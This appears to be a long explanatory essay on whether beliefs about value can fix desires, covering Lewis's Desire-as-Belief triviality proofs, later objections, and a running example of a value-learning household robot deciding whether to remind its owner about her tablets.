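# Can beliefs about value fix an agent's desires? The formal arguments and the practice of value-learning systems

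## Beliefs about value, desires, and machines that learn what to value

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether believing that something is good can be enough to make an agent want it. Since the 1980s, part of the argument has taken place within decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. The same question now faces people who design machines to act on uncertain beliefs about value. Suppose a household robot is 60% sure that its owner's wellbeing matters more than her stated wishes. She has told it not to remind her about her evening tablets, and one evening they are still in the box. What, if anything, does the robot's belief make it want?

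The robot's 60% belief that it is better to remind its owner about her tablets might make it want to remind her somewhat more than it wants to keep quiet. The belief might instead produce a desire with a strength of exactly 0.6, if desires have numerical strengths, or it might have no effect on the robot's desires. More facts might not help, because the robot is unsure what matters. It could know everything about the tablets and its owner's moods and still be at 60%.

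### The Humean view and its opponents

On the Humean view, no belief, not even a belief about what is good, necessarily brings a desire with it. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, wrote that reason is "the slave of the passions". In *Desire as belief II* (1999, reprinted from 1996), the American philosopher David Lewis took "passion" to cover every desire, including calm ones, and "reason" to mean whatever regulates belief. On this reading, Hume's point is that our actions serve our desires according to our beliefs. The 60% can move the robot only if the robot also has a desire from somewhere else, such as a standing desire to do whatever matters most. The belief only directs that desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the Humean view as probably still the dominant one, with supporters both among those who think there are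 moral facts and among those who don't.

Anti-Humeans think that some beliefs can move an agent without help from an earlier desire. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) gives them a good example, in which belief seems to override desire. A philosophy department must choose between Neiss, who is your old friend and a pleasure to work with, and Meane, who is neither but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others are cold, and that a cold desire to hire the best candidate moved you.

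That reply is fair, but if "desire" covers every state that moves us, then it is true by definition that only desires move us. The question becomes whether a belief could be one of those cold desires, or could be enough to produce one.

Humeans argue that a belief can't be a desire because the two have different directions of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so contrary evidence counts against it, whereas a desire is supposed to get the world to match it and can survive any amount of evidence that the world doesn't. A single state that was both would have to yield to that evidence and also persist despite it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anti-Humeans reply that one state could be both if it were directed at two propositions. For example, the same state could be a person's belief that she ought to keep her promise and her desire that she keep it. Many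 anti-Humeans don't need such a state, because they hold only that a belief can cause a separate desire.

May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, defends that causal version with a case he adapts from Stephen Darwall. Roberta, a student from a comfortable small town, sees a film about the hardships of textile workers. She comes to believe that she has an obligation to help, and that belief causes her to start giving a few hours a week to a boycott. Humeans have to explain her action by a desire she already had. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, holds that reasoning can change a desire only if some desire is among its premises, and he takes Roberta's shock at the film as evidence that she already wanted others not to suffer. May thinks this adds a desire to the story to save the theory. Perhaps Roberta had that desire, but he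 sees no reason why she must have.

Someone could inspect the robot's workings, unlike Roberta's, but it is not obvious that this would settle much. A designer could make a plainly Humean machine by storing a permanent goal, "do whatever matters most", and letting the 60% credence guide how the robot pursues it. A designer could instead write a routine that creates a new goal, "remind her", whenever the credence passes some level, with no goal behind it. A Humean may want to call that routine a desire too, but May refuses to count a mere disposition to pass from one state to another as a desire. A good part of the dispute depends on whether that refusal is right, and inspecting the code would not decide that.

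Anti-Humeans have also defended claims of quite different strength. The strongest is that some beliefs are desires, so whoever installs the 60% belief has already installed a desire. A weaker claim is that some beliefs, though distinct from any desire, necessarily bring desires with them. On this view, no robot can have the 60% belief without some inclination to remind its owner, and a machine that seems to do so must lack a real belief about value. The weakest claim is that rationality requires desires to match beliefs about value. The unmoved robot can then exist, but it is irrational.

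Lewis deliberately did not separate the bolder claims. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that he regarded "beliefs that function as desires" and "desires necessarily connected to beliefs" as equivalent descriptions. Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, explains why he also saw no real difference between how agents are moved and how rational agents are moved. As a functionalist, Lewis thought that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, which includes its rational relations to other states.

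A Humean can accept the modest claim about what rationality requires. A belief and a desire can be distinct states, each able to exist without the other, even if an agent who has one and lacks the other is irrational. People likewise often hold contradictory beliefs, though rationality forbids it. Michael Smith, a defender of the Humean theory, made this point in 1994, and Bradley and Stefánsson used it against Lewis in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015). Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that a thesis about how rational desires track beliefs about goodness is not anti-Humean. They add that if the thesis were about ordinary people, everyday weakness of will would be enough to refute it, without any argument from decision theory.

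Hájek and Pettit read Hume as denying that any belief rationally requires a desire, even in a perfectly rational agent. *Belief and Motivation* (2013) argues for the anti-Humean conclusion that belief can rationalize motivation. It starts from the requirement that a rational agent be motivated to do what it believes it has most reason to do, which Smith's kind of Humean could well grant. Piller thinks that even Humeans must accept some such requirement, because an agent not motivated by its own view of its reasons "just would not be rational". Humeans and anti-Humeans would then differ over which facts give reasons.

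Part of this dispute is about which views count as Humean. An anti-Humean link, in the broad sense, is any connection from beliefs about value to desires that is either necessary or rationally required, and a Humean who follows Smith can accept the rationally required kind. It is less disputable that if beliefs about value fixed the desires of every possible agent, they would fix the desires of rational agents too. So a proof that beliefs about value cannot fix rational agents' desires in a given way also rules out the stronger claim that they fix every possible agent's desires in that way.

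### Credence and desirability

Whether a link of this kind is consistent with the rest of rationality depends on what else rationality requires. The usual account is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a minimal account, on which an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability by its own standards. The theory does not cover which desires are the right ones to have.

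A *credence* is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that obeys the axioms of probability. The robot's credence that wellbeing matters more is 0.6, so its credence that wellbeing does not matter more is 0.4. The credence in X *given* E, written P(X | E), is the credence that X and E are both true, divided by the credence in E. *Conditionalization*, the standard rule for learning, sets an agent's new credence in X to its old credence in X given E when the agent learns E and nothing more.

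Suppose the robot overrides an instruction for its owner's own good, and she scolds it. Before this, the robot had a credence of 0.6 that wellbeing matters more, and it put the chance of a scolding at 0.25 if that is true and 0.5 if it is not. The probability that wellbeing matters more and she scolds it was therefore 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the probability that wellbeing does not matter more and she scolds it was 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. After the scolding, its credence that wellbeing matters more is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.2), or about 0.43.

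The *desirability* of A, written V(A), measures how strongly the agent desires that A be true. Richard Jeffrey, who built the version of decision theory that Lewis used, accepted a suggestion from the statistician Leonard Savage that V(A) is the news value of A: how much the agent would welcome hearing that A is true. Most propositions could come true in better and worse ways, and Jeffrey's formula averages over them:

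V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · V(A ∧ Sᵢ)

Here the Sᵢ are possibilities of which exactly one is true, and "A ∧ Sᵢ" means that A and Sᵢ are both true. In words, the desirability of A is the average desirability of the ways A could be true, weighted by the agent's credence in each way given A.

Back to the tablets. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose the robot assigns these desirabilities:

| | She takes the tablets | She does not |
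|---|---|---|
| The robot reminds her | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The robot keeps quiet | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The best outcome is that she takes the tablets unprompted, and the worst is that the robot annoys her with a reminder and she still doesn't take them. If the robot's credence that she takes them is 0.7 given a reminder and 0.3 given silence, then reminding her has desirability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Silence has desirability 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the robot prefers to remind her.

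Suppose the robot then learns that she is in a foul mood, which lowers the two credences to 0.4 and 0.2 but changes none of the numbers in the table. The desirability of reminding her drops to 0.48 and that of keeping quiet to 0.52, so the robot now prefers to keep quiet. A belief has changed a desire, but Humeans can accept this because the belief was about what would happen, and the desirabilities of the outcomes did not change. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe beliefs and desires as entangled in this way on the standard picture, except at the level of complete possible worlds, which are specified in every detail. How much an agent desires one of those worlds does not depend on its beliefs. Learning about her mood therefore leaves the robot's desires about complete worlds unchanged, but the 60% credence seems as though it should affect them, because it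 is a belief about what matters.

Jeffrey's theory is *evidential* decision theory, because the weights P(Sᵢ | A) measure how far the truth of A would be evidence for each Sᵢ. *Causal* decision theory uses weights that measure how far A would bring about each Sᵢ, so the two can disagree about an act that is a sign of a good outcome but does not cause it. Lewis favoured the causal theory as a guide to action, but Hájek and Pettit explain that he used Jeffrey's formula here because the thesis he was testing concerns how desirable a state of affairs is. Winning a million dollars, for example, is highly desirable whether or not anything you do would bring it about.

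### Desire-as-Belief

Lewis's version of the anti-Humean link is a single equation. For each proposition A he introduced a second proposition, Å ("A-halo"), most naturally read as the proposition that A is good. *Desire-as-Belief* is the thesis that for any rational agent

V(A) = P(Å)

That is, the agent desires A exactly as strongly as it believes that A is good. Let A be the proposition that the robot reminds its owner, and suppose the robot is certain that a reminder is good if and only if wellbeing matters more than stated wishes. Its desire to remind her must then be 0.6 before the scolding and about 0.43 afterwards.

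In the tablet example, though, reminding her had a desirability of 0.69. Jeffrey's formula allows a robot to have that desirability and a credence of 0.6 that the reminder is good. Desire-as-Belief rules this out by adding the requirement that the two numbers be equal. This is what Hájek and Pettit mean when they call the standard theory, taken alone, perfectly compatible with Humean doctrine.

The equation is a slightly odd demand, because credences stop at 1 and desirabilities need not. It makes sense only for agents whose desirabilities have an upper and a lower limit and can therefore be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The equation also treats goodness as all or nothing. Piller compares being certain that a phone works half the time with thinking there is a 50% chance that it works perfectly. A credence of 0.6 that a reminder is good is like the second case, and leaves open how good the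 reminder would be.

The thesis gets most of its force from the order of its quantifiers, the "for every" and "there is" that the bare equation leaves out. In full, as Hájek and Pettit set it out:

∀A ∃Å ∀⟨P, V⟩: V(A) = P(Å)

For every proposition A there is a proposition Å such that, for every pair of credence and desirability functions that a rational agent could have, the desirability of A equals the credence in Å. Hájek and Pettit describe this goodness proposition as "etched in stone". For a given A, it is the same proposition for two different robots, or for one robot now and a year from now, even if their confidence in it differs.

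If the order is reversed, so that each agent at each moment may have its own goodness proposition, the equation becomes very easy to satisfy. If the robot's desire to remind its owner has strength 0.69 and the robot happens to be 69% sure of rain tomorrow, "it will rain tomorrow" could serve as Å, though nobody would call that a belief about value.

The fixed order implies that two rational agents with all the same credences must have all the same desires. In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) finds this stronger than anything Lewis meant to test, and so reads Lewis as letting the goodness proposition vary from agent to agent. Lewis's wording counts against this reading, because he posits one function that assigns a goodness proposition Å to each proposition A, and only then generalizes over credences.

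### Value learners

So far we have simply assumed the robot's 60% credence. A *value learner* is an artificial agent designed to form such credences, update them on evidence, typically about human behaviour, and act on them. Its credences are over candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome or course of events according to how valuable it is. One candidate might rank evenings by the owner's health and another by how closely the robot followed her instructions. The *correct utility function* is the candidate the designer intends the agent to find, and designs differ in what makes it correct.

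The alternative is to write the goal by hand, but hand-written goals tend to go wrong. A robot told to maximize the number of tablets taken might nag people at three in the morning or crush the tablets into their soup. If the designer forbids both, another problem will appear. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay for AI safety researchers, explains that even small errors in a specification can have bad results, so people are unlikely to arrive at a good one just by thinking hard. Machine learning, however, is good at using data to find the right hypothesis among a vast number, so perhaps the machine could learn the goal too.

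"Ambitious" value learning would mean inferring from human behaviour a utility function that captures what humans care about, and having the machine maximize it. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out an agent's goal from what it does. Researchers often use those methods for imitation, where the machine can at best equal the person it copies, but a machine that had the person's goal could do better. In the discussion under the essay, a reader objected that many goals are consistent with the same actions, so designers would again have to specify by hand how to interpret the data. The essay's author largely agreed, and doubted that ambitious value learning was the right aim.

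Value learning takes time even when it works. One practical problem listed in *What is ambitious value learning?* is that a machine may use its utility function to choose actions before that function has converged. Our robot is in this position, with two candidates at 60% and 40%. It cannot put off choosing until it has more data, because keeping quiet in the meantime is also a choice.

The robot's credences alone don't determine what it should do. If it acts on the most likely candidate, it reminds her. If it also weighs how much is at stake under each candidate, it may well keep quiet, since one missed dose could matter little under the health candidate while disobeying one instruction could matter a lot under the other. Both rules sound sensible, but they lead to opposite actions from the same 60% credence, so the designer has to choose a rule, usually some form of average over the candidates.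 Desire-as-Belief would be about the simplest rule available, since it takes the strength of each desire directly from a credence, but Lewis argued that a rational agent cannot keep following it once the agent starts to learn.

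## Lewis's proof that desire cannot equal belief in goodness

A designer could set a robot's credences and desirabilities so that it satisfies Desire-as-Belief at one time. But when the robot learns something, its credence in Å and the desirability of A change by different rules, so the two may no longer be equal. Lewis proved this twice, with a difficult argument in 1988 and a much easier one in 1996.

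Both proofs are easier to follow with a case in which the robot is unsure about two things at once. Suppose it is recharging in the hall, and does not know whether the owner's daughter will phone tonight with a reminder about the tablets. The owner has told her daughter not to do this either. Let A be the proposition that the daughter reminds her, and let Å be the proposition that this would be good. The robot divides its credence among the four combinations like this:

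| | A reminder would be good (Å) | It would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter reminds her (A) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The daughter does not | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The robot's credence in Å is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Its credence in Å given A is 0.3 / 0.5, which is also 0.6, so learning that the daughter had phoned would not change its credence that phoning was good. Suppose the desirability of A is also 0.6, so that Desire-as-Belief holds for A.

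### The 1988 proof

Conditionalization covers cases where an agent becomes certain of something, but a lot of experience is less definite than that. The robot might hear a muffled voice through the door and become somewhat more confident that the daughter is on the phone. Jeffrey's rule for such cases takes a set of alternatives E₁, E₂, and so on, exactly one of which is true, and lets the experience fix a new credence for each. The agent's credences *given* each alternative stay as they were, so the new credence in any proposition X is

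P_new(X) = Σᵢ P(X | Eᵢ) · P_new(Eᵢ)

This is a *Jeffrey shift*. Lewis compared how such a shift affects each side of Desire-as-Belief. As Hájek and Pettit summarize the proof, credence in Å changes as a linear function, while the desirability of A changes as a quotient of linear functions. The quotient arises because the weights in Jeffrey's formula for desirability are credences given A. Calculating them means dividing by the credence in A, which the shift may also change.

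To illustrate this with the earlier numbers, suppose the robot assigns desirability 1 to an evening with a good reminder and 0 to one with a reminder that is not good, which gives V(A) = 0.6 as before. Now suppose an experience changes its credence in "the daughter reminds her, and that is good" from 0.3 to x, while the other three cells stay in the same proportions to one another. Its credence in Å is then 3/7 + 4x/7, and the desirability of A is 7x / (2 + 5x).

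| x | Credence in Å | Desirability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 (no change) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

On a graph, the first formula gives a straight line and the second gives a curve. They meet at x = 0.3, where the robot started, and at x = 1, where it is certain that the daughter reminds her and that this is good. At every other value of x, the robot violates Desire-as-Belief. Lewis proved that, apart from trivial cases, for any agent who satisfies the equation, some Jeffrey shift leads to a state that violates it.

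### The 1996 proof

Lewis later called his first proof "needlessly complicated". His second proof requires only ordinary conditionalization. V_A denotes the agent's desirabilities after it has learned A.

1. V(A) = P(Å). This is Desire-as-Belief.
2. V_A(A) = P(Å | A). An agent who learns A is still rational, so Desire-as-Belief still applies to it, and its new credence in Å is its old credence in Å given A.
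3. V_A(A) = V(A). This is *Invariance*, the assumption that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged.
4. V(A) = P(Å | A), from lines 2 and 3.
5. P(Å | A) = P(Å), from lines 1 and 4.

Line 3 is hard to avoid within Jeffrey's formula, even though getting what we want often seems to end our wanting it. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams, 2010) explains that V(A) is already computed from credences given A. Someone who has learned A and then supposes A again has the same credences, so if the values of the complete worlds have not changed either, the average of those values must be the same. Whether Invariance is nonetheless false is the most disputed question in the later literature.

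Line 5 is the *independence claim*. Nothing in the proof depended on which rational agent we chose, so the claim must hold for all of them at all times. This is already hard to believe, because it implies that learning that something has happened can never be evidence about whether it is good. Suppose the daughter is sensible, knows her mother well, and would probably not ring unless ringing would do some good. Then news that she has rung should make the robot more confident that a reminder was a good idea, which contradicts the independence claim.

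Lewis next shows that rational agents could not go on treating the two questions as unrelated, as our robot does. This answers a defender of Desire-as-Belief who might insist that they do treat them that way. Suppose a visiting nurse, whom the robot trusts completely, leaves a note: "Either her daughter reminds her tonight, or it would be good if she did." The robot learns "A or Å" and nothing else. This rules out the bottom right cell of the table, where there is no reminder and a reminder would not be good. The remaining credences add up to 0.8, so the robot divides each by 0.8.

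| | Before the note | After the note |
|---|---|---|
| A and Å | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| A and not Å | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Å and not A | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 |
| Credence in Å | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Credence in Å given A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Desirability of A | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The note raised credence in Å to 0.75 because it ruled out some of the possibilities in which a reminder would not be good and none of those in which it would. The desirability of A is unchanged. A entails "A or Å", so the note ruled out no possibility in which the daughter phones. All of these possibilities became more likely by the same factor, so their average value, weighted by credences given A, stays the same. The robot now believes to degree 0.75 that a reminder would be good and desires one to degree 0.6.

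The note is contrived, but many other changes of mind would also make the desirability of A differ from the credence in Å. Hájek and Pettit describe one in which an agent moves some credence from "neither" to "Å and not A". If the robot moves 0.1 in this way, its credence in Å rises to 0.7, but its credence in Å given A, and therefore the desirability of A, stays at 0.6. Bradley and List restate the argument with the opposite sort of news, that A and Å are not both true. After learning this, the robot would have a credence of about 0.43 in Å but would be certain that if the daughter phones, her phoning is not good. By line 4, the desirability of a reminder would have to be 0.

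Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, argue against Desire-as-Belief without the independence claim. They start from the fact that learning "A or B" leaves the desirability of A unchanged, whatever B is. Desire-as-Belief then requires credence in Å to stay unchanged too. But if B is Å itself, learning "A or Å" raises any positive credence in Å, unless the agent was already certain of "A or Å". So a rational agent would have to be certain, of each proposition it considers, that it is either good or true. They call this result, that whatever is not good must be the case, the Pessimistic Conclusion.

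### The premises

An opponent of the proof has to reject at least one of these:

1. Desire-as-Belief holds for every rational agent, both before and after learning.
2. Å is the same proposition before and after learning.
3. Jeffrey's formula gives the desirability of A, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Learning changes credences and leaves the values of complete worlds fixed.
5. Rational agents learn by conditionalization.
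6. Any proposition in which an agent has some credence, including "A or Å", could be the whole of what it learns, and learning it leaves a rational agent rational.
7. There is some proposition A such that the agent is neither certain whether A is true nor certain whether A is good.

Lewis wanted to give up premise 1. He saw that the proof also fails without premise 2, but he thought that if the goodness proposition could be chosen separately for each state of mind, anti-Humeans would win too easily for the victory to mean much.

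Invariance is not on the list because it follows from premises 3, 4 and 5. Bradley and List report that Lewis defends premise 4 by arguing that the specification of a complete world includes what is good in it. An agent deciding how much to value such a world has nothing left to be unsure about, so its opinions about goodness can't affect how much it values that world.

Suppose a designer patches the robot so that its desire for a reminder rises to 0.75 as soon as it reads the nurse's note. The note doesn't change the robot's credences about what the evening is like if the daughter phones, so the patch can raise the average only by making the robot value some of those evenings more than before. If the robot had an alternative that it valued at 0.7 whether or not the note came, it would prefer the alternative before the note and the reminder after the note and the patch. It could also have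 foreseen this switch and thought it a mistake, since by its earlier values a reminder was worth 0.6 even if the note was true. Anyone who rejects premise 4 has to explain why such a change is reasonable.

Williams carefully separates premises 5 and 6, which are easy to confuse. Premise 5 is about how to respond to total evidence, while premise 6 is about which propositions could be someone's total evidence. A person can fully accept conditionalization and still doubt whether anyone could learn a plain fact like A without changing any opinion about goodness. Williams thinks premise 6 is the natural one to resist.

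Presentations of the proof state premise 7 differently. Williams requires nonzero credence in all four cells of the table, while Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, requires it in only three. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* requires only that the credences in A and in Å both lie strictly between 0 and 1. The difference doesn't matter, because if A and Å are independent, as line 5 requires, and the agent is certain about neither, then the credence in each cell is the product of two positive numbers and is therefore positive.

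### Opinionation or indifference

Premise 7 sounds too weak for a defender of Desire-as-Belief to dispute. An agent that violated it would be either opinionated or indifferent, according to the title of Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi's paper, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995). Their proof was simpler than Lewis's first, and Lewis simplified the argument further in his second proof a year later. That proof also relies on Invariance, according to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*.

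The only agents that remain are *opinionated* ones, which have no uncertainty left, and *indifferent* ones, which desire everything equally. Suppose the robot thinks that any of three or more complete worlds might be the actual one. To escape Lewis's proof, it must be certain whether each world would be good, so by Desire-as-Belief the desirability of each is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Now suppose one world has desirability 1 and another has 0. The robot is uncertain whether the actual world is one of these two, because a third is still possible. The proposition that it is one of the two has a desirability that averages 1 and 0 and so lies strictly between them. By Desire-as-Belief, the robot is therefore uncertain whether that proposition is good, and Lewis's proof applies. The robot can escape the proof only if all the worlds have the same desirability, in which case it has no reason to do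 one thing rather than another.

This is a *triviality result*, a proof that a thesis can hold only for agents with extreme or uninteresting beliefs or desires. Lewis had proved a famous one about conditionals in 1976. He showed that, except in trivial cases, there is no fixed proposition "if A, then B" whose credence equals the credence in B given A for all rational agents. The difficulty is similar in both cases. Each thesis equates the credence in a fixed proposition with a quantity that depends on what the world would be like given A, and learning can change that credence without changing the quantity.

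Lewis's argument doesn't depend on numerical degrees of belief. In *Belief, Desire, and Revision*, Collins (1988) treated belief as all or nothing and showed that a version of Desire-as-Belief without degrees conflicts with plausible constraints on how to revise beliefs. A small example has the same structure as Lewis's argument. Suppose an agent desires A just when it believes that A is good, and that it starts with no opinion about whether A is true or whether A is good. It then learns that either A is false or A is good. It still doesn't believe that A is good, since A may be both false and not good, so it doesn't desire A. If it now learns that A is true, it can infer that A is good, so it starts to desire A. Merely learning that A is true has created a desire for A, which Invariance rules out.

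### Looser links

Hájek and Pettit argue that loosening the equation to a rough match does not avoid the problem, because the gaps that Lewis's argument reveals between desire and belief in goodness can be very large, in either direction. An anti-Humean might be content with a rough match because nobody thinks that people's desires match their beliefs about goodness exactly.

The gap between the desirability of A and credence in Å can be large. Suppose the robot has credence 0.0001 in A and 0.01 in Å, and treats the two as independent. It then learns "A or Å". Nearly all its remaining credence goes to possibilities where Å is true and A is not, so its credence in Å jumps to about 0.99. The desirability of A doesn't change. If desirability had to stay within some margin of credence in Å, it could be at most 0.01 plus the margin before learning and at least 0.99 minus the margin afterwards,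 so the margin must be at least 0.49. A margin of 0.5 would allow all of an agent's desires to have a strength of 0.5, whatever it believed.

Making desirability proportional to credence in goodness doesn't help either. In the example with the nurse's note, the constant of proportionality would have to change from 1 to 0.8 when the robot read the note. If V(A) = k · P(Å) for some fixed k above zero, we can repeat the five lines of the 1996 proof with k on the right-hand side. The k cancels at line 5, which gives the independence claim again. The claim also follows from any fixed rule on which more confidence that A is good always means a stronger desire for A. Under such a rule, equal desires must come from equal credences, which is all that line 5 requires. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the peculiar demand that desires and credences use the same scale.

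Russell and Hawthorne try a much weaker principle, with no formula connecting desire and belief in goodness. If you learn that A is good, then A should be good news to you, meaning more desirable than something you already take for granted, such as 2 + 2 = 4. From this they derive the absurd consequence that nothing good can be true. Suppose an agent learns A and then learns that A is good. It is already certain of A, so A is no more desirable to it than 2 + 2 = 4, and the principle fails. This seems less damaging than Lewis's result, because the principle was surely meant for agents who don't yet know whether A is true, and restricting it to them would block this derivation. Nothing so simple would rescue Desire-as-Belief, because the robot that read the nurse's note was still uncertain whether the daughter would phone.

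The other obvious assumption to question is that goodness is all or nothing. Collins considers what happens if it comes in degrees. One proposal is that an agent desires A to degree x just when it is certain that A is good to degree x. This fails even before the agent learns anything. Suppose a robot thinks A's goodness is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. It should desire A to degree 0.5, so the proposal implies that it is certain A's goodness is 0.5. But the robot is certain that A's goodness is not 0.5. A better proposal is that the strength of the desire equals the average of the possible degrees of A's goodness, weighted by the agent's credence in each. Lewis's 1988 paper already covered this version, as Williams notes, and the nurse only has to change the note slightly. If the robot learns that either A is true or A is better than it had expected on average, its estimate of A's goodness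 rises, while the desirability of A again stays the same.

However, Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, defends a form of averaging that is consistent with decision theory, in which the agent averages the goodness of the *world* given A.

### What Lewis refuted and what he left standing

Lewis said at the start of the 1988 paper that he would uphold Humeanism "against one sort of opponent". Others have seen much broader implications in the result. Hájek and Pettit quote the philosopher Graham Oddie, who rejects the proof, as saying that if it were sound, it would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value. Campbell quotes Ruth Weintraub's remark that the proof "entails subjectivism about ethics".

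These larger claims are hard to reconcile with the proof, which never uses the meaning of Å. We called Å the proposition that A is good, but the five lines are equally valid if Å is the proposition that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* makes this point against the idea that only believers in objective value should worry. Many subjectivists would like to say that a rational person desires things to the degree that she expects them to satisfy her, and if the proof is sound, they must reject that equation too. Collins doubts more generally that the logic of belief and desire could by itself establish that no belief about value can motivate, and he takes this as a reason to look for a faulty premise.

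The proof also does not refute line 4, V(A) = P(Å | A). This thesis is called *Desire-as-Conditional-Belief*, and Huw Price proposed it in 1989 as a rival to Desire-as-Belief. In the table for the nurse's note, P(Å | A) and V(A) are both 0.6 before and after the note. An anti-Humean could therefore say that the strength of a desire for A matches how confident the agent would be that A is good if it learned that A was true.

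Lewis did not claim to refute this. According to Campbell's reconstruction, he argued that it is another thesis in disguise, which he called *Desire by Necessity*:

V(A) = P(G | A)

G is a single proposition, the same for every A, saying roughly that something objectively good happens. The step from one to the other is short. The agent would welcome the news that A to the extent that it would expect things to be good after learning A. So V(A) equals the desirability, after learning A, of something trivially true, such as "either the daughter phones or she doesn't". G is the goodness proposition for that triviality. If Desire-as-Conditional-Belief still holds after the agent learns A, the desirability of the triviality is the agent's new credence in G, which is its old credence in G given A.

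Lewis called Desire by Necessity a "comparatively simple and unproblematic version" of anti-Humeanism and complained only that it was "not the right form". Campbell notes that he did not try to refute it. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* later argued that, together with three other reasonable conditions, this thesis too can hold only in trivial cases.

Lewis's complaint is easier to understand if we imagine building a robot that satisfies the thesis. We would give it one permanent goal, that G be true, and let it want other things according to how likely they make G, much like the robot with the permanent goal of doing whatever matters most. A Humean could describe everything this robot does in terms of one desire and many beliefs. The Humean would object only to the further claim that every rational agent must have the same desire. The claim about Meane and Neiss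 was instead that a belief could move you by itself.

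## Objections to Lewis's premises

Critics of Lewis's proof disagree about where it goes wrong. Some reject the formula he used for desirability. Others deny that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged, or doubt that an agent could learn something like "A or Å" and nothing else. A few think that no sensible anti-Humean ever believed Lewis's equation.

### Measuring desire causally

Lewis measured desire with Jeffrey's evidential formula, even though he preferred causal decision theory as a guide to action. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that an anti-Humean can escape the proof by measuring desire with the causal theory too. Williams reports that they object to separating what an agent desires from what it has reason to choose. It would be odd if you wanted something to happen, all things considered, and had it entirely in your power,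 yet were rational in preventing it.

Desire and choice diverge in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that you would also take the open box beside it, which holds a thousand dollars. According to causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because doing so can't change what is in the closed one and gets you an extra thousand. But if you cared only about money and woke up the next day unable to remember your choice, you would probably hope that you had taken only the closed box, because that would be a sign that you were rich. Williams thinks this is a serious problem for causal decision theorists, who must either loosen the tie between desire and choice or explain away the hope.

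The causal value of A is

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(w) · u(w)

where the sum runs over complete worlds w, u(w) is the value of w, and Pᴬ(w) is the agent's credence in w on the *counterfactual* supposition that A. The standard example is about Lee Harvey Oswald. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, Kennedy would probably have survived. Jeffrey's P(w | A) goes with the first way of supposing, and Pᴬ(w) goes with the second.

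If value is calculated with the causal formula, the proof fails at Invariance. Suppose you think the closed box is as likely to be full as empty, and you value each dollar equally. Taking both boxes then has a causal value of $501,000. If you trust the predictor completely and learn that you have taken both, you conclude that the closed box was empty, so the causal value of taking both falls to $1,000. Schwarz shows in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that, in general, after an agent learns A, the causal value of A equals its old *evidential* value. Invariance can therefore hold for causal value only where the two kinds of value already agree.

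Williams replies that a very similar contradiction can be proved without that step. Williams compares an agent with credences P to a second agent whose credences, Pᴬ, are those the first has on the counterfactual supposition that A. Supposing A a second time makes no difference, so the two agents give A the same causal value. If Desire-as-Belief holds for both, they must also have the same credence in Å, so Pᴬ(Å) = P(Å). This is the causal counterpart of Lewis's independence claim. To derive a contradiction from it, Williams needs an account of how Pᴬ works, and causal decision theorists disagree about that.

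On one version of the theory, Pᴬ(X) is the agent's estimate of the objective chance of X given A. Suppose a robot knows the chances, and they equal the credences we used earlier for the daughter's phone call. The chance that a reminder would be good is then 0.6, both overall and given that she phones, so the equation holds. But the chances could instead have matched the robot's credences after the nurse's note, which were 0.75 overall and 0.6 given that she phones. A robot that knew those chances would violate the equation. Williams has to assume that such chances are possible. Someone who thinks the goodness of a phone call can only have a chance of 0 or 1 could reject that assumption.

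Another version uses causal hypotheses, each of which specifies what depends causally on what. The agent finds its credence in X given A and each hypothesis k, and then averages:

Pᴬ(X) = Σ P(k) · P(X | A ∧ k)

If an agent is certain of one hypothesis, the average has only one term, P(X | A). Causal and evidential value are then the same for that agent, and Lewis's original proof applies to it. Desire-as-Belief is supposed to hold for every rational agent, so one exception refutes it. A robot designed with a single fixed causal model of the household would be such an exception.

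The version that escapes Lewis's argument uses *imaging*. Collins describes evidential and causal decision theorists as disagreeing about how to revise credences, with the former conditionalizing on A and the latter imaging on it. An agent images on A by moving its credence in each world where A is false to the closest world where A is true. Suppose every world has exactly one closest A-world, and Å means "if A were true, things would be good".

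The nurse's note then poses no problem. After reading it, the robot has a credence of 0.375 that the daughter phones and this is good, 0.25 that she phones and this isn't good, and 0.375 that she doesn't phone but it would have been good if she had. Imaging on the phone call moves the last 0.375 to worlds where she phones and this is good. Those worlds now have a total weight of 0.75, so the causal desirability of the call is 0.75, which equals the robot's credence in Å. Williams shows that, on this reading of Å, the equation Pᴬ(Å) = P(Å) holds as a matter of logic.

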